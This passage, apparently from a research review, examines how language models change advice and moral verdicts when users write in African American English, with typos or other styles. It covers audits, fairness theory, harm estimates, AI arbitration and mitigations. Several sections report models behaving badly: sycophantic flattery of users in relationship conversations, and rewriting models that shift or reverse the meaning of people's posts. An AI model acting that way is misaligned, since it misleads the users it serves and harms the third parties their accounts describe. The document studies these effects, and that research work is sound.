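Dialect had a different effect from the other signals. How the prompt signalled the user's race also mattered more than which race it signalled. The researchers found that signals of the same kind for Black and white users changed answers in nearly the same way (0.98), while different kinds of signal for the same group had much less similar effects (0.66).

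That conclusion is right, but part of it is unsurprising. The names appeared in an extra line presented as the model's memory of the user. If the line itself affects the answers, it will do so whether the name is Tyrone or Brad. The low figure for dialect is also partly due to noise. The researchers averaged the effect of names over many names per question but had only one AAE version of each question, and noisier measurements lower a correlation even when the underlying effects match.

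The AAE versions were better than those in many studies. GPT-5 nano wrote them, and a native speaker checked all 546 components used to assemble the questions, correcting two. Some wording may still be a problem, as when "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" became *I done had unexplained weight loss for two days*. In AAE, *done* usually marks something completed, so a reader might think the weight loss had stopped.

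Because of this inconsistency, an audit's conclusion can depend on which signal it uses. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one signal suggested that the model favored Black users while another suggested the opposite, and the difference was too large to be chance. An auditor who used only one kind of signal would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of signals about a third of the time. An auditor who used only dialect would have done so in six of the nine combinations.

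GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, showed only small racial gaps in the salaries it recommended. Its recommendations to Black users ranged from 0.1% below to 1.8% above those to white users, depending on the signal. In a smaller sample of questions, its average recommendation varied from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on which signal, if any, the prompt contained. OLMo2, a much smaller model, recommended salaries about 8% lower when the question was in AAE. On a $90,000 salary, that is $7,200, over twelve times the largest gap Neplenbroek and colleagues found. The two figures come from different models, but they suggest that the dialect of the question can affect recommendations far more than the identity of the person who wrote the preceding conversation.

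### Can models tell who is writing?

These studies suggest that a model may give worse advice to a user who writes in AAE without inferring that the user is Black. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the race of each prompt's writer. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 almost always answered correctly. When the only signal was AAE, Llama answered "Black" 14.5% of the time, GPT-5.2 9.7% and OLMo2 never. Yet OLMo2 had the largest gaps in advice between AAE and standard English.

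Models do little better with ordinary conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, to guess the traits of PRISM users. The scores below are equivalent to the percentage of correct guesses:

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the commonest group | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
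| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

A model's activations may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers, so the researchers also trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama and Gemma. These were usually slightly more accurate than guessing. Like Kimi, they did best on English proficiency, which a reader can often judge from the writing.

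This is compatible with Yang's finding that a classifier can use a model's internal representations to tell AAE from standard English almost perfectly. Yang's texts were full of dialect, while PRISM participants mostly typed ordinary questions to a chatbot. Recognizing a dialect is also easier than recognizing a person's race, because many Black users don't write in AAE.

A model's poor guesses about a writer may still affect its advice if it acts on them. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before a cruise, and asked them to describe each question's author. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, although the questions contained no evidence about the author. GPT-5 nearly always declined. The models that guessed usually described a white, urban, well-educated man. Because the study explicitly asked for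 a guess, it doesn't show that models form one when they answer normally.

Tonneau and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's guess about a user's race affects its advice. After they controlled for the question, its readability and the race they had signalled, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,239 higher when it had guessed that the user was Black. But it made the guess in response to a separate prompt, and some feature of the text could have influenced both the guess and the salary. Readability also predicted the answers for every model and type of advice, though sometimes in opposite directions. When the text had a higher reading level, GPT-5.2 tended to recommend lower salaries and OLMo2 higher ones.

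It is therefore safer to describe a gap by the signal that produced it. The experiment showed that OLMo2 recommended lower salaries for questions in AAE, but saying that it "discriminated against Black users" adds a cause that the experiment didn't establish. People who write in AAE would be worse off in either case. The cause matters mostly for deciding what to fix, since teaching a model to ignore users' race might not stop it from reacting to particular words.

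### Results for age

Studies disagree on how a user's age affects salary advice. Kearney and colleagues found that models recommended lower salaries to older users, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower recommendations for younger users. Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest that this is because younger people more often talk about looking for a job. The two teams used different models, and Kearney and colleagues controlled for gender and ethnicity. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

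The models probably didn't recognize older users. When Kimi guessed the ages of PRISM participants, it never chose "55 or over". But a model that can't identify a writer's age group can still treat age groups differently because they write differently. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), models from three companies ranked posts using only their text. They all favored posts by people aged 65 or over and ranked those by people aged 25 to 34 too low. Both patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for topic, length and sentiment, so something else about the writing seems to have mattered, though it is unclear what. Preferring to read someone's post is also very different from siding with them in a quarrel.

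None of these experiments isolates teenage slang. All the PRISM age groups are adults, and the nearest evidence is probably the lower-case patient messages.

### Results for education

Education made less difference than almost any other trait in the experiments of Neplenbroek and colleagues, and Kimi's guesses about it were no better than chance. Education also seemed to matter little in the ranking experiment. Claude and Gemini at first appeared to favor authors who had not finished high school, but this preference disappeared after adjustment for topic and other features. A smaller bias remained against authors whose education had ended with high school.

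This is only partly reassuring, because a person with little schooling may still write a chatbot an ordinary question. A comparison of groups therefore provides little evidence about the minority whose writing contains many errors. The patient messages with typos are more relevant to them. Those typos changed the models' advice but did not significantly increase "stay at home" recommendations. However, random wrong letters are a crude imitation of the misspelled car story, whose writer makes errors that follow from how the words sound, such as *alot* and *usualy*.

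Limited English may be a greater risk than limited schooling, because models can detect it more easily. None of these studies varied English proficiency while keeping the question the same.

### From advice to moral verdicts

These effects are unlikely to be the same size for moral verdicts. Dialect could matter more in a quarrel than in a salary question, which lists the job, the city and the applicant's experience, so that the answer depends little on the asker's character. The verdict on a quarrel may depend on whether the narrator is honest or considerate, and dialect affects how models rate such qualities. However, dialect could matter less than it does in the medical questions, which are only a sentence or two long, so a few words of dialect make up more of the text than they would in a full account of a quarrel.

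As with advice, to find out how models judge narrators who write in African American English (AAE), an auditor probably has to use accounts written in AAE, because using a name or a label instead could suggest the opposite effect.

Audits of moral verdicts usually start a new chat for every story, so they have largely avoided the problem of earlier conversation. Real users sometimes continue an existing chat. If one narrator of the car story has just been planning a luxury holiday and another has been looking for work, the model may judge the refusal to lend the car differently. It might seem reasonable to expect more generosity from the narrator who can afford the holiday. An auditor should keep the earlier conversation the same when testing style, and could then vary it separately.

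The comparison with physicians is also worth copying. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, but an auditor could ask several groups of readers, including people who use the dialect, to judge both versions of each story. If most readers gave both versions the same verdict and the model did not, the model's change would be hard to defend as a response to something relevant in the style. This test would not catch a prejudice the readers shared with the model.

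*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) is the closest existing link between the two kinds of audit. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues gave seven models medical, legal, salary and political questions, along with 500 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They signalled the user's age, gender or ethnicity through names, explicit labels and earlier conversations. Across all the tasks, these signals had broadly similar effects on average but could still lead to different conclusions about bias. The most explicit signals generally produced the largest gaps.

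The experiment left the posts in their authors' own words, apart from removing tags such as "(23F)", so it doesn't test a narrator's style. Its main measure for the forum posts could also miss a bias. Weeber and colleagues chose 250 posts whose authors the crowd had blamed and 250 whose authors it had cleared, and recorded how often each model agreed with the crowd. If a signal makes a model blame an extra 5% of the narrators in each half, its agreement rises by 5 points on the blamed half and falls by 5 on the cleared half, so its overall accuracy doesn't change. Counting how often the model blames the narrator would reveal the shift. This count needs only the models' yes-or-no answers.

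## When a style effect is unfair and how much harm it could do

A well-built audit might find that a model blames narrators more often when they write in African American English (AAE). That finding alone would not show that the model treats them unfairly, because how people tell a story can be evidence of how they behaved. It also would not show how much the difference matters to the people who get the verdicts.

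### When style is evidence

A model that ignored tone altogether would miss things that a sensible friend would notice. In the car story, the narrator writes *she missed the interview*. A narrator who wrote *surprise surprise, she missed the interview* would report the same fact but sound pleased about it. A reader could reasonably think worse of that narrator, since refusing someone out of spite is worse than refusing because your patience has run out. And if the account is precise about the empty tank but vague about the refusal (*the car didn't end up being available*), the narrator may know that the refusal looks bad.

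Tone is weak evidence, though, because it shows how the narrator felt when writing. Someone who writes an hour after a shouting match will sound angrier than someone who waits a week, and both may have been calm when they refused.

The case for letting dialect, spelling or slang affect a verdict is much weaker. A feature of the writing is evidence of bad conduct only if people who behaved badly are more likely to write that way than people who behaved well. A narrator who grew up speaking AAE may write *she be bringing it back* whether they acted kindly or cruelly, and a narrator who can't spell "interview" will misspell it either way. Even if some group turned out to behave slightly worse on average, so that its style weakly predicted bad conduct, a moral verdict is about what one person did, and a narrator can fairly object to being blamed for what other people who write similarly tend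 to do.

The one clear exception is a quarrel about a text message, where the wording is part of the conduct. *Nah lol* may well be a rude answer to a cousin who needs a lift to an interview. Even then, a fair verdict depends on how the cousin would have taken it, and she may text the same way.

The effect of teenage slang is harder to classify as fair or unfair because age matters to blame. Most people expect less of a fifteen-year-old than of a forty-year-old, so a model that infers from slang that the narrator is young, and judges more gently, may be reasoning well. But many adults use the same slang, and the model would excuse some of them for an immaturity they don't have.

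### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists have tried to state precisely when a prediction treats someone unfairly. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been just as likely had that person belonged to a different group. They write this as

P(Ŷ with A = a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A = a′ | X = x, A = a), for every possible prediction Ŷ.

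In this slightly simplified notation, A is the person's actual group, a′ is some other group and X is everything else the model sees. The comparison changes the person's group and everything the group affects, and holds everything else fixed, such as the person's underlying character.

In the best-known example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer charges more to insure red cars because aggressive drivers tend to choose them. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, although they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer therefore overcharges them, even though it never looks at race. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a simple linear version of the example, using both race and car color removes the unfairness, because the insurer can then work out how much of the preference for red is due to aggression.

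The same thing can happen with a blunt narrator. Suppose that how blunt an account sounds is the sum of the narrator's contempt for the cousin and the bluntness normal where the narrator grew up. These scores are invented:

| Narrator | Contempt | Local habit | Bluntness the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blunt-speaking community | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| The same person, raised elsewhere | 3 | 0 | 3 |

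A reader who judges by bluntness alone will think worse of the narrator in the first row, which makes the verdict counterfactually unfair. Knowing the local habit lets a reader allow for it and reach the same verdict on both narrators. So withholding the narrator's race or background from a model doesn't guarantee fairness, because the model may need to recognize a dialect to read the tone correctly, just as it needs to know AAE grammar to understand habitual *be*.

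Taken strictly, the definition would rule out any moral verdict that depends on facts the narrator's background helped to cause. This is awkward because a different upbringing would change more than the narrator's wording. Refusing to share a car may be a serious breach in a family where everyone shares them, and the quarrel might never have happened in a family where nobody does. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that let group membership affect a prediction in some ways but not others. For moral verdicts, the sensible variant would let background affect the verdict through what happened and what the two people owed each other, but not through dialect or spelling. A rewriting audit roughly tests this, because it changes the wording and keeps the quarrel the same.

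The mathematical definition also doesn't specify which groups to protect. Kusner and colleagues take the list as given, so someone has to decide whether schooling should be on it along with race. A model could fully satisfy the definition and still judge badly, for example by blaming every narrator.

### Testimonial injustice

One kind of unfairness to a speaker is testimonial injustice, in which a listener's prejudice leads them to give the speaker's word less credibility than it deserves (Fricker, 2007, *Testimonial Injustice*). In the central cases the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity. Fricker says that accent is a common trigger and carries an "epistemic charge" as well as a social one. She thinks it more often lowers a speaker's credibility a little than makes a listener reject something obviously believable. That small drop matters when the listener was already close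 to the line between believing and doubting.

Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury convicts him of rape even though his disabled left arm makes the prosecution's story impossible. He explains that he did odd jobs for his accuser because he felt sorry for her. The jurors take this as presumption, though it would have sounded kind from a white neighbor. Using tone as evidence is therefore risky, because what a listener hears as arrogance or contempt can depend on who is speaking.

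In the car story, the narrator would suffer testimonial injustice if the use of AAE made a reader doubt that the tank came back empty. A reader who honestly misunderstands *she be bringing it back* makes what Fricker calls an innocent error, which is not testimonial injustice. A reader who believes every word but blames the narrator more because the account is in AAE is counterfactually unfair, but this isn't testimonial injustice either, because the reader has not given the narrator too little credibility. Narrators on a forum usually admit what they did, so much of any style bias in moral verdicts could be of this last kind.

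Whether a language model can commit testimonial injustice is debatable. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies the term to models that systematically rank down, mistranslate or fail to recognize contributions in non-dominant languages. But part of Fricker's definition is that the relevant kind of stereotype resists counter-evidence because of some ethically bad feeling about the group, and it's far from clear that a model has such feelings. Mistranslation also sounds more like the innocent error she excludes.

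An objection to Fricker's account makes this matter less. Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, imagines a segregated society in which Black people rarely get more than basic schooling. Arthur, a Black applicant, taught himself accounting, but Simon, an employer, doesn't believe he can do the job. Simon's generalization about Black applicants is reliable in his society, and he feels no ill will. Yet he still disbelieves Arthur about his own abilities, and Arthur goes without work, much as he would if Simon despised him. A model that has learned an association from its training text is more like Simon than like the jurors. Maitra also argues that someone can be at fault for failing to gather evidence that was easy to get. That seems a fair standard for companies that sell the models, since linguists have described AAE grammar in detail and testing a model on it is cheap.

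### Hedging as doubt or habit

Hedges are the hardest case because only some of them are evidence. If the narrator writes *I think she usually brings it back with no gas*, the "I think" may be just a way of talking, or it may mean that the narrator isn't sure, and an unsure narrator has a weaker excuse for refusing.

How much a reader should infer depends on how often the narrator hedges when certain. Suppose that one narrator in five is really unsure about the gas, and take two invented writers:

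| | Hedges when unsure | Hedges when sure | Chance that a hedge means doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer who seldom hedges | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| Writer who hedges by habit | 90% | 60% | 27% |

For the habitual hedger, the last figure is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27. A model that reads every hedge as if it came from the first writer will badly underrate the habitual hedger's confidence. This error would affect some people more than others, since hedging was most common among low-status witnesses in the Durham courtroom recordings.

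A reader can often tell the two writers apart from a long account. Someone who writes *I guess I'm kind of her only cousin in town* hedges about things they plainly know, so their hedge about the gas is little evidence that they were unsure. A reader who sees only one sentence can't make that comparison.

The stakes also matter. Maitra discusses Fricker's example of an honest but very shy speaker who avoids eye contact and pauses mid-sentence, leading a listener to conclude that he is lying. Fricker considers this an innocent error because such a manner usually signals insincerity. Maitra agrees if a neighbor is explaining why he missed lunch, but not if a police officer dismisses a rape victim's report because of her manner alone. The officer could have checked her report and had a duty to do so. By that standard, a chatbot that treats a hedge as real doubt in casual talk about a cousin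 does little wrong. It would do more wrong if a tenant hedged about whether the landlord ever gave notice and the chatbot told the tenant to give up without asking about it.

### Who is harmed by harsher and softer verdicts

A harsher verdict can wrong the narrator, who may give in or apologize for something that needed no apology. A softer verdict can also do harm, because clearing the narrator too easily puts the blame on the cousin, who is not there to object.

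Fricker holds that giving someone too much credibility on a single occasion is not a testimonial injustice, partly because credibility, unlike money, is not generally scarce. That may be true in a lecture hall, but it's hard to defend in a quarrel. If the cousin says she filled the tank and the narrator says she didn't, believing one of them more means believing the other less. Fricker herself calls Tom Robinson's trial a zero-sum contest between his word and his accuser's. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) disagrees with her, arguing that credibility can be finite and that both too much and too little of it can wrong people.

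Leniency can also harm the person who receives it. Fricker describes a professor who asks a junior colleague for criticism before a conference. The colleague admires her too much to find the mistakes, so the professor is worse off for being trusted. Fricker also allows that someone who is overpraised throughout his upbringing, and becomes arrogant and closed to criticism, may have been wronged by the accumulated praise. A person who asks a chatbot about every quarrel, and is told each time that the other person was at fault, could end up in a milder version of the same position.

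Sycophancy complicates the question of which narrators a style effect hurts. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic classified 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships as sycophantic, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall, and reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, halved the rate for relationships. Suppose that a model flatters narrators who write polished prose and is franker with those who write in AAE. It treats the AAE narrators unfairly, but some of them get better advice. The worst off may be the people the polished narrators describe, such as a cousin or girlfriend. An audit that counts only how often the model blames narrators can't show whether the flattering verdict or the franker one was wrong.

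### A rough estimate of the harm

No measurement exists from which to calculate the harm, but a simple sum gives an idea of the scale. All the inputs here are assumed. Suppose that 20% of disputes are borderline, and that writing in a certain style raises the chance of blame by 10 percentage points in those disputes and has no effect on the rest. The overall gap is

0.20 × 10 points = 2 points,

or 20,000 extra blamed narrators for every million accounts written in that style. If the model would blame half the narrators in the 200,000 borderline disputes when they wrote in standard English, it would now blame 120,000 instead of 100,000.

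Confining the effect to borderline disputes is plausible because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that other kinds of rewrite flip verdicts most often there. Still, the 20% and the 10 points could both be far off. Other values give very different totals:

| Share of disputes that are borderline | Extra blame of 2 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
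| 40% | 8,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

The largest total is 80 times the smallest, so the estimate is useful mainly for seeing which facts an audit would have to establish.

A million accounts in one style is also a large number. In Anthropic's sample, about 7,000 conversations in every million were requests for guidance about relationships. If 5% of those were in that style (another invented figure) and every one led to a verdict, a 2-point gap would mean about seven extra blamed narrators per million conversations. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about 700.

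The totals are net figures, so they can understate how many people a style affects. But each mistake may be less serious than the word "mistake" suggests, because reasonable people would disagree about a borderline dispute anyway. The unfairness lies mostly in the pattern, which no user can see, because each narrator gets one verdict and cannot know what verdict the same story would have received in different prose.

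### Where models already weigh people's accounts

Personal advice is the most common of these uses, and usually the one with the least at stake in a single conversation. Still, an Anthropic study found that people told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, and only 22% mentioned having sought support elsewhere. Whether a user pushes back could also matter as much as spelling. In the same study, Claude's replies were sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back, and in 9% of those in which the user did not. People who were brought up not to argue may therefore get less agreement than people who argue readily, and an audit that stops at the model's first reply would miss this difference.

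More can depend on a model's answer when the person asking for help has no lawyer. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, report that 27% of federal civil cases in the United States from 2000 to 2019 had at least one party without a lawyer. In state courts, which receive about twenty million civil cases a year, the share is about three quarters. Courts have begun to receive filings with invented citations from people without lawyers, a sign that some of them are using AI. A chatbot doesn't decide these cases, but a tenant may never file if it says the landlord was probably in the right.

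Lou and Shin tested how small OpenAI models handle messy writing on 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. Accuracy generally fell when they put a typo in every fourth, third or second word, though more typos didn't always lower it further. Adding irrelevant descriptions of scenery also tended to lower accuracy. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. The sample was small, the models (such as GPT-4.1-nano) are old, and few people make a mistake in every second word. Lou and Shin also suggest that the gap between lawyers' prompts and everyone else's may widen as models improve. That seems unlikely for spelling and grammar, since the most capable models coped best with ungrammatical sentences when rating moral acts.

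Missing facts are probably a greater danger than typos. Court officials told the Federal Judicial Center that filings by people without lawyers often leave out important information or bury it in a long narrative. Lou and Shin cite research in which models given incomplete requests silently filled in the missing details 41% of the time. If a tenant doesn't say whether the rent was paid, even a model that reads every sentence correctly has to ask or assume. Style could then cause harm, because what the model assumes may depend on what sort of person seems to be writing, though nobody appears to have tested this.

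Arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute accept a private decision instead of going to court, is a more formal use. The American Arbitration Association launched an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025, and Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes it as the first tool that a major arbitration body has used to generate awards. The association refined it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, it now handles commercial as well as construction cases, provided that there are two parties, both agree to use it and the case rests on documents alone. The process runs as follows:

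1. Each party submits its claims, arguments and evidence.
2. The AI summarizes them, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The AI analyzes the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can comment on the analysis.
4. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

Style is unlikely to matter much in these cases. Businesses in a construction dispute will often have lawyers to write for them, and a case decided on documents alone is less likely to depend on whether a witness seems believable. The summaries also put both sides into the same neutral prose before the arbitrator reads the AI's analysis. But if a style effect did occur, the parties would struggle to detect it. They can correct errors in the summary of their claims, but they never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, a 2026 report by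 Bloomberg Government, says American courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct or bias, and generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning.

The scale is still small. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) noted that the tool had issued no awards as of March 2026, although the association now reports early results on its page, with cases resolved 20–25% faster. On January 29, 2026, the California Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly.

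*The AAA® AI Arbitrator* also describes a separate product, the Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a non-binding simulated decision to help with planning and settlement. Using it is closer to asking a chatbot about a quarrel, because nobody from the other side checks the account. If the simulator judged clumsily written accounts more harshly, a small builder without a lawyer might settle for less than the claim was worth, and no arbitrator would see the case.

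### Compared with human judges

The courtroom experiments found that people react to style too, so the fair comparison for a model is whoever would otherwise have judged the account. Lou and Shin describe a study of a mock online court in which lay people and trained lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower on average, though there were exceptions in both directions. But the lay writers were also worse at reporting the legally relevant details, and a judge should mark a claim down for that, so the study doesn't show that the judges were prejudiced against plain writing.

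For everyday quarrels, the alternative to asking a model is often asking a friend, who has the large advantage of knowing how the narrator normally talks. A friend can tell a habitual "I guess" from real doubt and would never misread *she be bringing it back*. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have nobody else to ask, and slightly biased advice could easily be better than none.

Human biases also differ from one judge to the next, so a person who is unlucky with one may do better with another. When millions of people consult the same model, its bias disadvantages the same narrators every time, and asking again doesn't help. But a model's bias is much easier to measure because a model, unlike a human judge, can decide ten thousand pairs of nearly identical disputes in an afternoon, with no memory of the previous one.

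## Attempts to reduce style effects

A model's bias should be easier to correct than a judge's, because developers can retrain the model, adjust its internal calculations or change the text it reads. Researchers have tried all three against dialect bias, but they mostly measured trait ratings or preferred wording, so how these methods affect moral verdicts is partly a guess.

### Training a model to give equal scores

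Kondapally and colleagues tried to close the gaps in trait ratings by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, which means training the finished model a little further. They recorded the score Llama gave each SAE tweet when shown that tweet alone, then trained it to give the same score to both the SAE and AAE versions. If Llama had rated the SAE tweet 2 for rudeness and the AAE tweet 3, the target for both was 2. The training used about 1,400 pairs and took an hour.

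When the fine-tuned model rated tweets separately, the standardized gap shrank for six of the twelve traits, but the paper is inconsistent about which six. The results section includes laziness, unsophistication and incoherence among the improvements, and reports wider gaps for intelligence, determination, articulation, sophistication, aggression and rudeness. The introduction, however, lists intelligence, articulation and sophistication as improvements. In side-by-side ratings, the gaps shrank for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression and grew for the other eight traits. The training may have carried over poorly to side-by-side ratings because the target scores came only from separate ones.

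If the results section is right, the gaps in rudeness and aggression, which probably matter most for blame, grew in the setting that most resembles one narrator telling a story. But some of this growth may be an artifact, because Cohen's *d* divides the average gap by the spread of the gaps. If training cut the average gap in rudeness from 0.4 points to 0.2 and the spread from 0.8 to 0.25, *d* would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 even though the model would treat the two writers more equally than before.

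The training, which was intended to make Llama fairer, also made it much more likely to rate strangers for stupidity from their tweets. Before training, Llama refused to rate about 40% of the tweets, typically on the grounds that it should not profile or judge people. Afterwards, it refused about 5% of the AAE tweets and 3% of the SAE tweets. The ratings before and after training therefore cover different tweets.

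A more basic objection is that copying the SAE score makes standard English the norm. Kondapally and colleagues reply that they chose the SAE scores because these were less negative, and that they aimed to close the gap, not to hold up SAE as a standard. They accept that equal scores could leave the source of the bias in place. The choice seems fairly harmless for politeness ratings, since few AAE speakers would mind being rated as polite as SAE speakers. It is riskier for moral verdicts. If a model clears the SAE narrator of the car story partly because the prose is tidy, this training would teach it to clear every narrator, and the cousin would be worse off each time. A developer could avoid this by training on verdicts from people who had read both versions, but collecting them would cost far more than an hour of training.

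### Steering a model towards AAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a method that does not change the model's weights. The researchers gave six open-weight models the beginning of a real AAE tweet and asked which of two endings followed best. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", the models chose between "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room", and five of the six chose the standard ending. Across the whole collection, the preference for standard wording was strongest with stacked negatives such as *ain't nobody*.

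To reduce this preference, the researchers altered the models' activations:

1. They took 7,000 AAE tweets with SAE translations and averaged the difference in activations between the two versions. This gave a direction that points from SAE to AAE, much as Cho and colleagues found a direction from bad acts to good ones.
2. They added random noise to the models' representations of AAE features, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They selected the four layers where this did most to revive the preference for AAE endings.
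3. When a model read a new text, they added a multiple of the direction to its activations in those layers. A setting called β controlled the strength.

They compared steering with a plain instruction, an instruction with four worked examples, and LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. These are averages over the six models:

| Method | AAE ending chosen after AAE text | SAE ending chosen after SAE text | Same sentiment label for both dialects |
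|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 84% | 69% |
| Plain instruction | 42% | 84% | 71% |
| Four examples | 45% | 85% | 73% |
| Light fine-tuning | 48% | 83% | 72% |
| Steering | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Steering did best on both AAE measures for every model. The first column measures wording, and a chatbot that drifts into standard English could still judge everyone fairly. The last column is closer to a moral verdict, although the models were not asked who was at fault. They labelled each tweet positive, negative or neutral, and the label should be the same in both dialects. Steering raised agreement by eight percentage points, but nearly a quarter of the pairs still got different labels. Some of this disagreement comes from unstable models and imperfect translations.

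The size of the improvement is also uncertain for some models. Earlier in the paper, Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63% of the time without steering. In the comparison of remedies, it chose that ending 43% of the time without steering and 61% with it. The researchers attribute such differences to separate sets of tweets, but random samples of this size would hardly ever differ by 20 points.

At the chosen settings, steering barely changed the models' scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and only Phi-3 became much worse at predicting standard English. Stronger steering did more damage. At the highest setting, Phi-4 chose the SAE ending after SAE text 68% of the time, down from 89%. Three AAE speakers on the research team, who did not know which continuations came from steered models, thought the steered ones matched the writer's dialect better in 73% of comparisons and worse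 in 10%.

Researchers who adapt the method to moral verdicts should check why a gap between dialects closes. Steering adds the AAE direction to every text, including those in SAE, so it could close the gap by making the model judge SAE narrators as harshly as AAE narrators. Removing the direction might avoid this, but a model with less information about dialect might be more likely to misread *she be bringing it back*.

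### Telling a model to ignore style

Users can try an instruction without access to a model's internals. Kondapally and colleagues told Llama that people can express the same meaning in different dialects, and added "Do not let dialect influence your evaluation". In the main text, they report that this reduced bias in side-by-side ratings and for several traits in separate ratings, and sometimes worked better than fine-tuning. In an appendix chart caption, however, they call the changes small and mixed, and the side-by-side results unstable. They found that the effect depended on the exact wording and varied between runs.

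The plain instruction produced a weak result in the steering study partly because of how the researchers tested it. They told the models to judge by meaning and disregard dialect-specific wording, then counted how often the models chose the ending in the writer's dialect. A model that followed the instruction would have no reason to prefer that ending. When the researchers instead asked for the most stylistically consistent ending, three models chose the AAE ending somewhat more often and two chose it less often.

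Instructions to ignore style sometimes help a little, but not enough to rely on. Similar warnings did little for the mock jurors at Duke and did not reliably help models ignore distractors. A strict instruction could also lead a model to overlook tone that is real evidence.

### Longer reasoning

Having a model reason before it answers might make its verdict depend more on the facts. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning removed the significant correlation between moral and grammar ratings in all eleven affected models. But those models had mainly been misjudging the grammar, so the result provides little evidence about blame. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, extended thinking made verdicts only slightly more consistent across question formats.

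Asking a model to explain its reasoning in standard English is not enough to remove the effect of dialect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) converted 2,850 multiple-choice questions into African American English and told models to explain their reasoning in Standard American English before choosing an answer. Gaps in accuracy between the dialects remained. A model that misreads a sentence can reason carefully from the wrong facts. Having the model restate the facts and letting the narrator correct them would probably help more.

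### Rewriting every account in neutral prose

To hide a narrator's style from the judge, one model can rewrite each account in plain standard English and a second model can judge only the rewrite. Ideally, the judge would then see the same text from all four narrators of the car story. The narrator can also check the rewrite first and point out mistakes such as "she once returned it with no gas", whereas no one may ever notice a misreading by the judge.

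Converting dialect to the standard language can also help models understand the text. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) does this for Greek dialects and acknowledges that the conversion erases some social signals. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects more strongly to translating AAE into SAE before a model reads it, because this erases the dialect and leaves the bias in place. That objection seems right for a chatbot that edits people's writing. It is weaker if only the judging model sees the rewrite, but the system would have to rewrite every later message too, or the bias could return with the first follow-up question.

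The greater danger is that rewriting changes the meaning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve political posts and told them to keep the user's voice and meaning. Software scored each post from 0 (against the topic) to 1 (in favor) before and after the rewrite. Gemma 3 12B shifted the average score significantly on all six topics, towards "in favor" on every one except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. In the paper's opening example, a writer says AI "might be a useful tool" for education, and the improved version removes that doubt by beginning "Let's embrace the potential of AI".

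Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, write that the models "consistently changed the direction" of posts. Despite that wording, the shifts reported in the main analysis are mostly changes in how strongly a post supports or opposes something. The analysis leaves out rewrites that switched sides, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. A judge who reads only the rewrite relies on the narrator to catch such a reversal. Full reversals can happen, as in an example from *Stance Drift* (2026), where a person agreed that people should abandon the use of AI, but after a chain of AI steps the message expressed strong disagreement.

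Part of the shift in the political posts may come from the scoring. The software compared each post's embedding with the average embeddings of posts for and against the topic. If supporters wrote more neatly than opponents, tidying up any post would raise its score without changing the opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the scores moved as expected when they gave the models an ideology, so the scores do reflect opinion, but they may also reflect polish. The prompts also asked for improved, polished or more engaging posts. A request for neutral prose might distort the meaning less, or distort it differently, such as by making a one-sided quarrel sound balanced. In a user study by Abdulhai and colleagues, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

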